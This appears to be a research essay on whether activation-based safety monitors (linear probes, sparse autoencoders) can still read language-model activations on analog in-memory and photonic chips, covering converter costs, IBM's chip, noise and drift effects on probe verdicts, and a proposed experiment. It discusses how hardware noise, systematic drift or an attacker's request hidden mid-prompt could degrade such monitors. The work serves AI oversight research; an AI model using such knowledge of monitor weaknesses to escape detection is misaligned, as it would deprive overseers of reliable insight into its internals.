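The calculation leaves out wiring, chip area, timing and off-chip bandwidth, any of which could be a bigger obstacle than the conversions. Each readout point needs a path to a converter. Giving each of the 4,096 numbers its own converter takes up area. Sharing a few converters saves area but delays some conversions, and an analog signal can drift during the delay.

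Off-chip bandwidth is easier to estimate, at least for the two digital designs with fixed weights. At the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second, reading every layer of Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits would produce 2.2 GB per second for each user, and reading one layer would produce 70 MB per second. Liu and colleagues put their whole system's output at about 250,000 tokens per second. Reading all 36 layers, with 2,880 numbers each, at the same precision would produce 26 GB per second, a fifth of the capacity of one of the system's 128 GB-per-second links. Reading one layer would produce 0.7 GB per second, less than 1% of a link's capacity.

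## Analog in-memory chips: what is digitised and what is not

The readout estimate was for a hypothetical chip that could either digitise its layer outputs or pass them on as analog signals. Real analog in-memory chips do both. One IBM chip kept the hidden layers of a small network (those between input and output) analog throughout, but digitised the result of every multiplication when it ran a larger network. Designs for language models convert signals to digital often enough that the residual stream is digital, although some newer circuits do not expose intermediate values that researchers can obtain on a GPU.

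### Multiplication in a crossbar

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. Each row carries one input, each column produces one output, and the conductance of the device at a crossing stores a weight. If $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$ and $G_{ij}$ is the conductance between row $i$ and column $j$, the current leaving column $j$ is

$$I_j=\sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}$$

In *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*, Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues (2026) derive this from Ohm's law, which gives the current through each device, and Kirchhoff's current law, which gives the sum of the currents down each column.

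The first layer of the toy network turns the input (1, 2) into (−1, 3) before ReLU. One of its weights is −1, and a conductance can't be negative, so the crossbar uses two devices per weight. Current from one counts as positive and current from the other as negative. With inputs as rows and outputs as columns, the conductances are

$$G^{+}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^{-}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

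Suppose the rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts and one unit of conductance is 10 microsiemens, so 0.1 volts across one unit produces a current of 1 microampere. The positive devices deliver 1×1 + 2×0 = 1 microampere to the first column and 1×1 + 2×1 = 3 to the second. The negative devices deliver 1×0 + 2×1 = 2 microamperes to the first column and 0 to the second. Subtracting the negative currents from the positive ones gives (−1, 3), the same result as in software.

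A crossbar performs all its multiplications at once without moving the weights, so one that holds 512 by 512 weights performs 262,144 multiplications in a single step. No circuit measures the current through an individual device, so only the column totals can be digitised, and whether they are depends on the circuit at the end of each column.

### Why converters cost so much

The obvious circuit to put there is an analog-to-digital converter (ADC). *ISAAC* (Shafiee, Nag and colleagues, 2016) proposed a crossbar accelerator with ADCs, which accounted for roughly half of the chip's area and power. *Time-to-Digital Converter (TDC)-Based Resonant Compute-in-Memory for INT8 CNNs with Layer-Optimized SRAM Mapping* (2026) cites 59% as the ADCs' share of power in conventional designs.

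Precision is the main reason. Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate, and the fluctuation shrinks only with the square root of the capacitance. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, explains what this means for a converter that thermal noise limits: one more bit requires half the noise, which takes four times the capacitance and therefore four times the energy. Murmann estimates the energy of one conversion as

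$$E = 100\ \text{fJ}\times b + 1\ \text{aJ}\times 4^{b}$$

where $b$ is the effective number of bits, the resolution left after noise and distortion. A picojoule (pJ) is a thousand femtojoules (fJ) or a million attojoules (aJ).

| Effective bits | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 pJ | 0.004 pJ | 0.60 pJ |
| 8 | 0.80 pJ | 0.07 pJ | 0.87 pJ |
| 10 | 1.00 pJ | 1.05 pJ | 2.05 pJ |
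| 12 | 1.20 pJ | 16.8 pJ | 18.0 pJ |

So an extra bit costs little up to about 8 bits, and the fourfold rule takes over somewhere past 10.

Crossbars reach that high-energy region sooner than the precision of their inputs would suggest. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) explain in *SMART-AIMC* that when a column adds many products, the largest possible total grows in proportion to the number of rows, but the typical total grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,024 rows, typical totals occupy about a thirty-second of the range, so the converter needs five extra bits to resolve them. Murmann also arrives at about five extra bits, for 1,152 rows. 4-bit inputs therefore need about 9 effective bits, at 1.2 pJ per conversion, and 8-bit inputs need about 13, at 68 pJ.

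Making columns taller still saves energy up to a point, because one conversion covers all the rows in a column. Murmann recommends at least a few hundred rows. Andrulis and colleagues compared designs on an image-recognition network, and those that summed 512 values with a 7-bit converter or 2,048 with an 8-bit one used less energy overall than those with smaller or larger sums. To save more than this, designers have to convert less often.

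### IBM's 2023 chip

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that can pass signals between layers without digitising them. Its 34 tiles hold a total of 35 million phase-change memory devices. Each device contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when glassy, and electrical pulses set the proportion of the two. Each weight uses two or four devices, half adding to the total and half subtracting from it.

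The chip represents activations as pulses of different lengths. They move through it as follows:

1. An input pad receives 512 numbers of 8 bits each and turns them into pulses of 0 to 255 nanoseconds on 512 parallel wires.
2. Each pulse switches on one row of a tile for as long as it lasts. Current flows through the devices at a fixed voltage, and the charge from each column collects on a capacitor. That charge is the sum of each pulse length times the corresponding conductance.
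3. The tile compares the voltage on every capacitor with a steadily changing voltage, called a ramp. A column's output pulse ends when the two cross, so the length of the pulse represents the column's total.
4. The new pulses travel either to another tile, as its inputs, or to an output pad, where 512 counters measure their lengths and record them as 8-bit numbers.

One common kind of analog-to-digital converter consists of a ramp, a comparator and a counter. IBM's tiles contain the ramp and the comparators, and the output pads contain the counters. Only a counter is therefore needed to turn a pulse travelling between tiles into a digital number, but the chip has just six output pads.

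Ambrogio and colleagues ran two speech networks on this hardware. The first recognises 12 spoken keywords, and the second transcribes whole sentences.

| | Keyword network | Transcription network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on analog tiles | About 0.8 million | 45 million |
| Hardware | 4 tiles on one chip | 142 tiles on five chips |
| Result, with software in brackets | 86.1% of keywords correct (86.8%) | 9.3% word error rate (7.5%) |
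| Activation functions | On the tiles | On a host computer |
| Hidden activations | Pulses | 8-bit numbers |

The keyword network processes a one-second recording in 2.4 microseconds. Its two hidden layers produce 512 values each, and the tiles apply ReLU by cutting off pulses that would represent negative numbers. The signal is digitised only at the final output, so in normal operation a monitor could read the input sound and the output keyword but none of the hidden-layer values.

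The transcription network leaves a much fuller record. Its layers multiply vectors element by element, which the tiles can't do, so every result went through an output pad to the host computer and came back as a new input. The team had the hardware to run only one chip at a time in this experiment, so they ran all 2,513 recordings through the first chip, saved the outputs, fed them to the second, and so on through all five. Although about 99% of the arithmetic was analog, the experiment produced files of intermediate activations as a by-product.

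### Sending a copy to an output pad

The program that runs the keyword network from end to end does not make the hidden activations available, but a different program on the same chip can obtain them. During testing, Ambrogio and colleagues measured the activations after both layers and compared them with software results. They also collected the results of single tiles for 1,000 recordings to calibrate the chip.

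Perhaps the chip could even do this while the network runs. The wiring between tiles can send the same pulses to several tiles at once. In a separate test, the team sent pulses from one input pad to all six output pads at once, and no error exceeded 5 nanoseconds. They don't report sending a hidden layer to the next tile and an output pad together, but it seems feasible wherever a route is free. The counters would work as the pulses arrived, so the copy shouldn't delay the next layer.

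The amount of data is manageable. Two hidden layers produce 1,024 numbers per recording, as many as the network takes in, for a total of 8,192 bits. If the chip processed recordings back to back, copying all these numbers out would take 3.4 gigabits per second, about 9% of the capacity of its 38.4-gigabit-per-second external connection. A device listening to one person would produce 8,192 bits for each second of speech.

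Energy could be a bigger obstacle. A tile on its own performs 20 trillion operations per joule. The most efficient of the five transcription chips performed 12.4 trillion, using about 60% more energy per operation, and Ambrogio and colleagues attribute the drop to supporting circuits such as the pads. Since that network sends every result through a pad, 60% is a rough guide to the extra energy needed to digitise everything. Copying both hidden layers of the keyword network would also digitise nearly everything, so the overhead might be similar. But each tile has a programmable controller that sets the routes, so if occasional checks were enough, an operator could copy both layers for only one recording in a hundred and use correspondingly less extra energy.

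### Why transformers need digital values

The chip can't store pulses, so the next tile has to take them in as the previous tile emits them. A language model's attention uses the record of earlier tokens at every step, so the chip must keep that record for as long as the conversation lasts. As Ambrogio and colleagues write, "Digitization becomes a necessity for transformer attention". It is also necessary for any other model that has to hold data between steps.

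The same difficulty applies to the residual stream, because the chip has to hold the stream while a block computes the vector to add to it. A designer who stores the stream digitally to solve this problem also creates the copy that a monitor needs.

*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, lists normalisation, softmax and activation functions as steps that can force frequent conversion between analog and digital and use up the savings from analog multiplication. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, is especially awkward because it needs an exponential for every token and then a division by the sum of those exponentials.

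Designers usually put digital processors next to the analog tiles. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) describes an architecture in which each tile has its own analog-to-digital converter, which outputs signed integers, and nearby digital cores handle activation functions and normalisation. Ambrogio and colleagues also plan to put digital circuits close to the tiles in a future chip. Activations would still be digitised, but they would no longer have to leave the chip between layers, as they did in the transcription experiment. Reading them would then depend on whether the designers had provided a way to get them off the chip.

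### Attention that stays analog

*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) describes an attention circuit that could store earlier tokens in gain cells instead of digital memory. Each gain cell holds a voltage on a capacitor, and a transistor turns this voltage into a current. Chips can rewrite gain cells faster and more often than phase-change or flash memory, so these cells suit a record that grows with every token.

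For each token, attention uses a query, a key and a value vector. One array stores the keys and another stores the values. The new token's query enters the first array as pulses, and the array multiplies it by all the stored keys to produce the attention scores. A circuit then drops the negative scores (ReLU in place of softmax) and sends the rest as new pulses straight into the second array, which multiplies them by the values. Counters digitise only the final result, at 32 levels.

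The attention scores therefore never become digital. Manea, in a section of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), explains that the number of scores grows with the length of the text, and converting them all could cancel the advantage of analog computing. For the circuit's window of 1,024 tokens, the extra conversion work would be fairly modest. Each attention head produces 1,024 scores per new token, and the counters at its output already take 1,024 readings, 64 from each of 16 sub-arrays. Counting the scores too would roughly double the number of readings.

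An overseer has somewhat less flexibility with an analog chip than with a GPU. Fused attention on a GPU also discards the attention weights, but software can switch to a routine that keeps them, whereas it can't rewire a finished analog circuit. Software could still recompute approximate scores from the queries and keys, which enter the circuit as digital values that could be copied. These scores wouldn't exactly match the circuit's, because the stored voltages decay with a time constant of 5 milliseconds in the silicon version and gain cells don't multiply quite linearly.

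The residual stream remains digital in this design. Digital circuits add up the sub-arrays' readings, and the attention output stays in digital form from there. A probe on the stream would still work, but it would be harder to study which earlier tokens a model attends to. This is all based on simulations of a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, not on a working chip. Leroux and colleagues estimated that attention would use up to 100,000 times less energy than on a GPU, while Ulmann and colleagues put the maximum at 10,000 times less.

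### Designs without converters

Designs advertised as having no ADCs may still produce digital values. The paper that cites the 59% figure calls its time-to-digital design "ADC-less", but the circuit that replaces the ADC performs the same function and also outputs bits. *LIMO* (2025) reduces each column total to a single bit. Training that takes the hardware into account preserves accuracy on image classification. A monitor could read these bits with little overhead, but the readings would be distorted, showing only whether each total was above or below a threshold.

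According to the *ScAN* page of DARPA, the US military's research agency, the Scalable Analog Neural-networks programme aims to eliminate data converters by connecting analog networks directly to the analog output of sensors. The programme started in 2025 and will run for 54 months. The first phase is to demonstrate intermediate-scale systems, and the second is to scale up to large networks. Midwest Microelectronics Consortium's *Scalable Analog Neural-networks (ScAN)*, a summary of the call for proposals, gives the target as a thousandfold reduction in power.

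*Military researchers to brief industry in May on ScAN artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a trade report in Military & Aerospace Electronics, identifies the obstacle as the "digital storage of intermediate results" in current designs. An activation monitor would read those stored results. If ScAN meets its goals in full, its networks will resemble IBM's keyword network on a larger scale, with no readable layer between the sensor and the decision. The consortium's summary describes a narrower goal of removing converters "at the raw sensor level", which would still allow conversions deeper in the network. In either case, the programme is for networks that process sensor data on devices with limited power, and a network that classifies radar or camera signals produces no text for an overseer to read instead.

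### Mixed designs for language models

Language-model designs are moving towards using digital circuits for the operations most sensitive to error and analog circuits for most of the multiplication. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, applies this approach to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Attention, the output layer and any experts shared by all tokens run digitally. They hold only 5 to 6% of the weights but process every token, so analog errors there do the most damage. The experts most vulnerable to errors in programming their weights also run digitally. The remaining experts run on analog arrays with converters at their inputs and outputs.

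This division suits a monitor well because every expert's output returns to digital form before it joins the stream, and attention runs on hardware that software can control. The designers were aiming for accuracy rather than oversight, but analog noise gave them a reason to keep digital many of the values an overseer would want. The evidence comes from simulations on two models, OLMoE with 7 billion weights and DeepSeekMoE with 16 billion.

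A recent hardware experiment divides analog and digital work in a similar way. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips to run parts of language models with up to 8 billion weights. The chips multiply by the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and each computing core has converters for its inputs and outputs. Everything else is digital, including the attention calculation and the additions to the stream. Feng and colleagues warn against concluding that the complete model runs on the analog chips. This division helps monitoring because software already sends activations to the right place, using a database of which board holds which layer, and could presumably copy them too.

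They also found that diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many steps, tolerate analog noise better than ordinary models do. A monitor that read the stream at every step of a 256-step diffusion run would receive 256 times as much data as from one pass over the same text.

Coarser conversion can also save energy while keeping the outputs digital. Chen and colleagues propose arrays that can switch between finer and coarser conversion. They assign the finer setting to the outputs where rounding would most harm the model's predictions, and estimate that the linear layers would then run about seven times as efficiently as on an 8-bit digital design, with negligible loss of accuracy. They do not account for monitors when ranking the outputs. If a probe relied on a direction in the stream that barely affects the next word, the coarser setting could make that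 direction harder to measure without making the model's answers worse.

### Products on the market

Few companies sell analog in-memory chips, and their designs convert analog results to digital at every tile or array. Mythic, a US company, has the longest record. The press release in Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Launches industry-first AI analog matrix processor* describes its M1108 chip as having 108 tiles, connected by an on-chip network. Each tile contains flash cells, analog-to-digital converters, a small processor and digital memory. A tile's results are therefore already digital, and whether customers can copy them depends on the software and the connections, not the analog circuits.

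In June 2021 Mythic introduced the M1076 chip, which it offered singly or on a card with up to 16 chips and 1.28 billion weights (Mythic, 2021). A language model with 8 billion weights would need seven such cards, and its activations would have to pass between them. In an interview for *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, called the analog part "a matrix multiplier at the moment". He said that this covers 95% of the problem, and that Mythic has joined with Videantis, a maker of digital processors, to handle the other 5%. For its next generation Mythic has chosen flash cells from a subsidiary of Microchip, which already produces them in 40- and 28-nanometre processes.

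EnCharge AI, whose chief executive is the Verma of *SMART-AIMC*, announced its EN100 chip in May 2025 and opened it to developers through an early-access programme. Mobility Engineering's *In-Memory Computing Chip Is a Processing Breakthrough for On-Device AI Applications* reports that the company had signed a partnership with DARPA to develop the chip a year before the launch. According to the company's own research, each array's output must be converted to digital form because the rest of the chip needs digital inputs.

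## How analog noise affects a monitor

An analog chip gives a monitor different numbers than a GPU would, and two analog chips programmed with the same model also differ from each other. How much this error reduces a probe's accuracy depends on where the error enters and whether it is random or systematic.

### Errors in the computation and errors in the reading

On a GPU, the toy network's stream after the first layer is (1, 5), and the toy probe's score is 2. Suppose an analog chip computes (1.3, 4.8) instead. The second layer uses those values, so the network's output falls from 3 to 2.2. If the monitor reads the values correctly, the probe's score is 1.5, which is lower than on a GPU but describes the state that produced the output.

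Now suppose the chip computes the activations (1, 5) correctly, but the monitor's own converter reads them as (1.3, 4.8). The probe again gives 1.5, but this score is based on a state the model was never in, and the network outputs 3.

If a chip digitises a result before passing it to the next layer, a monitor can copy the exact number that layer uses. Any rounding error from the converter is already part of the computation, and copying adds no further error. Reading errors arise when a monitor taps an analog signal by a separate route, such as a spare output pad on IBM's 2023 chip. In the pad test on that chip, errors stayed within 2% of the longest pulse.

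Averaging several readings of one signal reduces random reading error. If noise in the computation itself changed the activations from (1, 5) to (1.3, 4.8), averaging can't recover the original values. A probe trained on noise-free activations may also misjudge a noisy model, even when every reading is correct.

### Kinds of analog error

| Error | When it changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
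| Programming error: a conductance misses its target | When someone rewrites the weights; differs between chips | Training the model to tolerate it |
| Read noise: a conductance fluctuates | At every evaluation | Averaging repeated runs |
| Drift: conductances change with age | Gradually after programming | A gain correction, or reprogramming |
| Offsets and gain differences between converters | Little from one input to the next | Calibration |
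| Rounding and clipping | Only when the signal or settings change | More bits or better ranges |

In the IBM study *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) focus on programming error because it dominates on the 64-core phase-change chip they based their noise model on. Programming error is what remains after the chip has repeatedly written and checked each device and adjusted it towards its target. Each chip's own error pattern then stays the same from one input to the next, which *RACE-AIMC* (2026) reproduces in simulation. Read noise instead gives a conductance a new value at each evaluation, which *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) attributes to thermal and flicker noise.

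Calibration gives each column one scale and one offset, which can correct a column that consistently reads 3% high. It can't cancel programming error, because each column sums the outputs of hundreds of devices with separate errors, and their combined effect changes with the input.

### How random noise moves a probe's score

Let *x* be an activation vector with *d* numbers and length ‖*x*‖. Suppose the error is random, has no preferred direction and is *r* times as long as *x*. Its squared length spreads evenly over *d* directions, so along any single direction its standard deviation is

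$$\sigma=\frac{r\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

A linear probe responds only to the part of the error along its weight vector *w*. If *s* is the distance of the score from the threshold, the activation lies at a distance *m* = |*s*|/‖*w*‖ from the probe's boundary. This distance is the margin. The verdict flips if the error pushes the activation across the boundary, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt d}{r\lVert x\rVert}\right)$$

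where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 numbers, √*d* is 64. For an example with a margin of 1% of the vector's length, the probability is Φ(−0.64/*r*).

| Error as a share of the activation's length (*r*) | Margin in standard deviations | Chance that the verdict flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.07% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 10% |
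| 1.0 | 0.6 | 26% |

An error ten times as long as the margin almost never changes the probe's classification, because nearly all of the error lies in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

The pooling rule can undo this protection. Suppose a harmless text has 4,000 tokens, each at this margin, with *r* = 0.2 and independent errors. A probe that raises an alarm based on the highest token score would give a false alarm about 94% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the highest score, as the probe chosen for Gemini does, cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √10 and makes a false alarm extremely unlikely. Even at *r* = 0.5, the chance would be at most about 10% for the whole text.

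### Why a small systematic error can matter more

Averaging doesn't help against an error that pushes every score the same way. Suppose *w* has length 1, all activation vectors *x* have the same length, and *w*·*x* is 0.11‖*x*‖ for harmful requests and 0.09‖*x*‖ for harmless ones. A threshold of 0.10‖*x*‖ gives both groups the 1% margin used above. If drift shrinks every activation by 10%, the scores for harmful requests fall to 0.099 times the original ‖*x*‖, and the probe misses all of them. Random noise of the same relative size would make it miss almost none.

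An operator who knows about this error can easily correct it. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, treat drift in phase-change memory partly as a shared loss of signal and correct it with one gain per layer. A monitor could also rescale each vector to a standard length before scoring it.

Some programming error is systematic too. Karfakis and Gupta found that between a quarter and a third of the squared length of the layer inputs in Qwen3-1.7B comes from an average that is the same for every input. A fixed error in a chip's weights turns this constant part of the input into a constant output error, which differs from chip to chip. If 30% of the error's squared length is constant and *r* is 0.5, the average flip rate over many chips at the 1% margin is still 10%. But a chip whose constant error raises scores by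 two standard deviations would falsely flag 41% of harmless examples at that margin and miss only 0.2% of harmful ones. Averaging test results over all chips would hide this problem, but setting the threshold separately for each chip would remove most of it.

Rounding errors can also be systematic. If a coarse converter rounds 100 activations of 0.4 to zero, a probe that adds them up gets 0 instead of 40. Errors of 0.4 with random signs would typically change the total by only 4.

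Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested this difference on digital hardware. They rounded activations inside language models and compared the effect with that of random noise of the same size. Where rounding deleted many small values, it harmed the models' ability to retrieve information from their context much more than noise did. But on Llama-3.2-3B, after a rotation that spread out unusually large activations, matched noise reduced accuracy on trivia questions 3.1 times as much as rounding did. Both results concern the model's abilities, so they support the argument about probes only by analogy.

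### What rounding does to probes on GPUs

GPUs also introduce small numerical errors, because they add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes and each order rounds differently. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests and three number formats. The 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or genuine. Khatri trained each probe in one configuration and tested it in the others.

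At the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between two runs, and no probe's accuracy moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. A larger share of verdicts changed once the models began generating text.

| Token the probe read | All verdicts that changed | Runs with matching text | Runs with different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.08% | None yet |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
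| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding changed which word the model chose, so the probe was then applied to a different text. Under BF16, changing the batch size changed the model's first generated token in 2.1% of cases, but the probe's verdict on the prompt in only 0.14%. By the 20th token, a quarter of the BF16 runs were producing different tokens. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no generated tokens and none of 201,960 verdicts.

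Accuracy changed much less than individual verdicts did because newly correct verdicts nearly offset newly wrong ones. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points. The probe's ranking of examples hardly changed, with AUROC moving by at most 0.05 points.

The flip rates also allow a rough extrapolation to larger errors. BF16 disturbed activations by about 1% of their length. FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, disturbed them about an eighth as much and flipped about an eighth as many verdicts (0.018%). This is expected if small errors flip only the examples closest to the boundary. If the proportion held, a 15% disturbance would flip about 2% of verdicts on a fixed text.

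That estimate is probably optimistic for safety monitors. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to noise, because they work on harder examples with few false alarms allowed and so have smaller margins. The noise was also larger in directions where activations vary more, which a probe may well use, whereas the derivation assumed equal noise in all directions. Rounding noise differed independently between batch sizes, so the study didn't test the persistent shifts an analog chip can produce.

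### Analog noise inside language models

Analog errors can be far larger than GPU rounding errors. Feng, Ye and colleagues used an effective weight error of 15% in measurements on their flash-memory cluster, and Llama-3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. If the errors of individual weights are independent, each layer's output vector is off by roughly 15% of its length, not counting errors from earlier layers. This is about 15 times the disturbance from BF16 rounding.

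Büchel and colleagues simulated the programming error of IBM's chip in Llama-3.2-1B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. They then retrained each model to imitate its original version on 20 billion tokens of text that the original had generated, while adding noise to the weights and clipping unusually large ones. Karfakis and Gupta simulated resistive memory (ReRAM), which also stores weights as conductances, one day after programming and with 6-bit converters. They recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining.

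| Model and test | Digital | With analog error | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, nine benchmarks (Büchel and colleagues) | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, nine benchmarks (Büchel and colleagues) | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Phi-4, average of several benchmarks (Karfakis and Gupta) | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

Lighter retraining can also help. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B under simulated noise from 37.98% to 70.74% by training only small sets of extra weights.

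Retraining the model changes its internals, so developers would probably need to retrain the probe too. The method of Karfakis and Gupta leaves the ideal computation unchanged. It multiplies a layer's inputs and outputs by rotation matrices, which spread large values over many channels, and then undoes the output rotation digitally. A monitor can use its old probe *w* if it reads a vector *x* after the inverse rotation, but if it reads the rotated vector *Rx*, it must use the rotated probe *Rw*. For any rotation *R*, (*Rw*)·(*Rx*) equals *w*·*x*, while *w*·(*Rx*) generally does not.

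Retraining also made accuracy more consistent across simulated chips. On the mathematics benchmark, the standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's accuracy across noise patterns fell from 8.1 points to 1.0. A monitor used on many chips would benefit if their activations also became more alike, but Büchel and colleagues measured only the models' answers.

The test closest to safety monitoring measured how often models refused prompts. Noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's refusal rate from 82.0% to 73.3% on harmful prompts and from 18.4% to 11.4% on harmless ones, so the gap between the two rates narrowed by less than two points. The model could still separate the two kinds of prompt about as well, but its threshold for refusing had moved. Llama-3.2-1B instead refused slightly more of both under noise. If a probe's scores shifted in the same way, its AUROC could stay high even though its alarm threshold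 was wrong.

A model can answer correctly even when its internals have changed. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small image-recognition transformers to tolerate simulated analog noise and compared their attention with that of the noise-free model. Ordinary noise training raised accuracy at the highest noise level from 2.1% to 58.9%, but the models could give correct, confident answers while attending to quite different parts of the image than the noise-free model did. Adding a penalty for these differences raised accuracy to 66.1%.

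A probe's position may also matter. In a 12-block model, Yao and colleagues found that attention stayed close to the original through block 8 and then diverged sharply, but Khatri's rounding errors grew by only about 1% per block. An earlier readout on an analog chip could therefore give a cleaner signal, though a probe may need a later layer to detect the property.

Storing the record of earlier tokens (the KV cache) in analog memory adds another source of error. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a noise model fitted to measurements from hundreds of chips. Across nine language models, the noise raised average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11.06 to 33.91. In Qwen3-8B, the similarity between the noisy and clean attention maps fell to 0.52, where 1 means identical. Keeping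 the first 8 tokens and the most recent 120 in digital memory lowered average perplexity to 11.95.

The tokens in the middle remain in analog memory because errors there barely affect perplexity. But an attacker may hide a request in the middle of a long prompt. A probe that scores every token can still examine the request as the model processes it, but one that reads only the last token depends on attention to carry information about the request forward, and noise in the analog memory could degrade that information.

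### An experiment on probes and analog noise

No published study appears to have tested a safety probe or a sparse autoencoder on analog hardware or under simulated analog noise. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) and *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) are among the closest work on autoencoders, but they study digital compression.

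Researchers already have much of what they need for such an experiment. They could train the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues on the clean activations of an open model and set a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations. IBM's published code for its noise-tolerant models could be used to simulate the chips. Each simulated chip would keep the same programming error throughout the test, with new read noise at every evaluation and drift simulated at several chip ages. Researchers should test both the original model and the version retrained to tolerate noise.

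The first comparison should feed the same text to every chip, so that any change in the monitor's verdict comes from the activations. In a second comparison, each chip would write its own answer and people would label that answer, since a verdict that changes along with the text may be correct. Adding noise only to the monitor's copy of the activations would measure reading error separately. Replacing the simulated error with random noise of the same size would show whether the error's structure matters.

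The results should report each chip separately, including the worst one, and give the share of harmful conversations caught at the original threshold as well as AUROC. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within about 0.2 points (one standard error) takes roughly 2,500 independent harmless conversations per chip. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers would also count how many directions switch on or off. A flip rate that is negligible for one probe could still change the autoencoder's list of active concepts, because with 16,000 directions and a flip rate of 0.07%, about 11 would change at every token.

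The team could then repeat the fixed-text test on a real chip, perhaps the flash-memory cluster, and try both setting a new threshold for each chip and retraining the probe on that chip's activations. If a new threshold restores detection, the noise mainly shifted the probe's scores, and calibration would be enough. If only retraining works, the activations still encode the property, but in a different direction. If neither works, the noise may have destroyed the information the probe needs, and a more precise readout of the same activations wouldn't recover it.

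## Photonic chips: the cost of measuring light

An electronic circuit can share a voltage with a second circuit and lose very little of it, but an optical detector has to absorb light to measure it. Ferreira de Lima and Prucnal note in *Primer on silicon neuromorphic photonic processors* that an optical signal gets weaker whenever it splits. A monitor on a photonic chip may therefore take light away from the computation, and an ordinary detector misses part of the information the light carries. These problems matter little if a chip converts its results to electronics after every multiplication, but much more if it passes light from layer to layer.

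### Multiplying by dimming and by interference

The simplest way to multiply with light is to dim it. If a lamp's brightness represents an activation of 2 and a pixel in front of it passes half the light, representing a weight of 0.5, the brightness behind the pixel represents their product, 1. A detector that collects light from many pixels adds up the products. Negative weights need a second set of pixels, whose total the chip subtracts, much as a crossbar uses two devices per weight.

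Other chips use interference. A light wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position in its cycle. Waves in step reinforce each other, and waves half a cycle apart cancel, so a wave that is half a cycle behind can represent a negative number. When two waves with amplitudes $x_1$ and $x_2$ meet in a splitter that divides light equally, the amplitudes at its two outputs are

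$$\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

This is the toy network's first weight matrix divided by √2. The input (1, 2) becomes (−0.71, 2.12), and multiplying by √2 gives the earlier result, (−1, 3).

A Mach–Zehnder interferometer consists of two beam splitters with an adjustable phase shift between them. Changing the phase shift changes how the light divides, which changes the weights. A mesh of 15 interferometers can mix six channels of light. An ideal mesh redistributes light without changing its total power, so a general weight matrix also needs components that dim or amplify individual channels.

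### What a detector misses

A photodetector produces a current proportional to the light's power, which is the square of its amplitude. For the toy input (1, 2), detectors after the splitter would read 0.5 and 4.5. The other toy input, (2, 1), comes out as (0.71, 2.12) and would give the same readings. The two outputs differ only in the sign of the first amplitude, which is carried by the light's phase, and the detectors don't measure phase.

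A reference beam recovers the sign. The chip mixes the signal *y* with a steady beam *r* in another equal splitter, measures both outputs and subtracts:

$$\frac{(y+r)^2}{2}-\frac{(y-r)^2}{2}=2yr$$

With *r* = 1, the first channel's reading is now −1.41 for one toy input and 1.41 for the other. Waves can be any fraction of a cycle apart, so measuring the phase completely takes another reading with the reference shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Each activation then consists of two numbers, and a monitor needs reference light at every point it reads. Developers could instead train a probe on power readings alone, but it would miss any property that shows up only in the phases.

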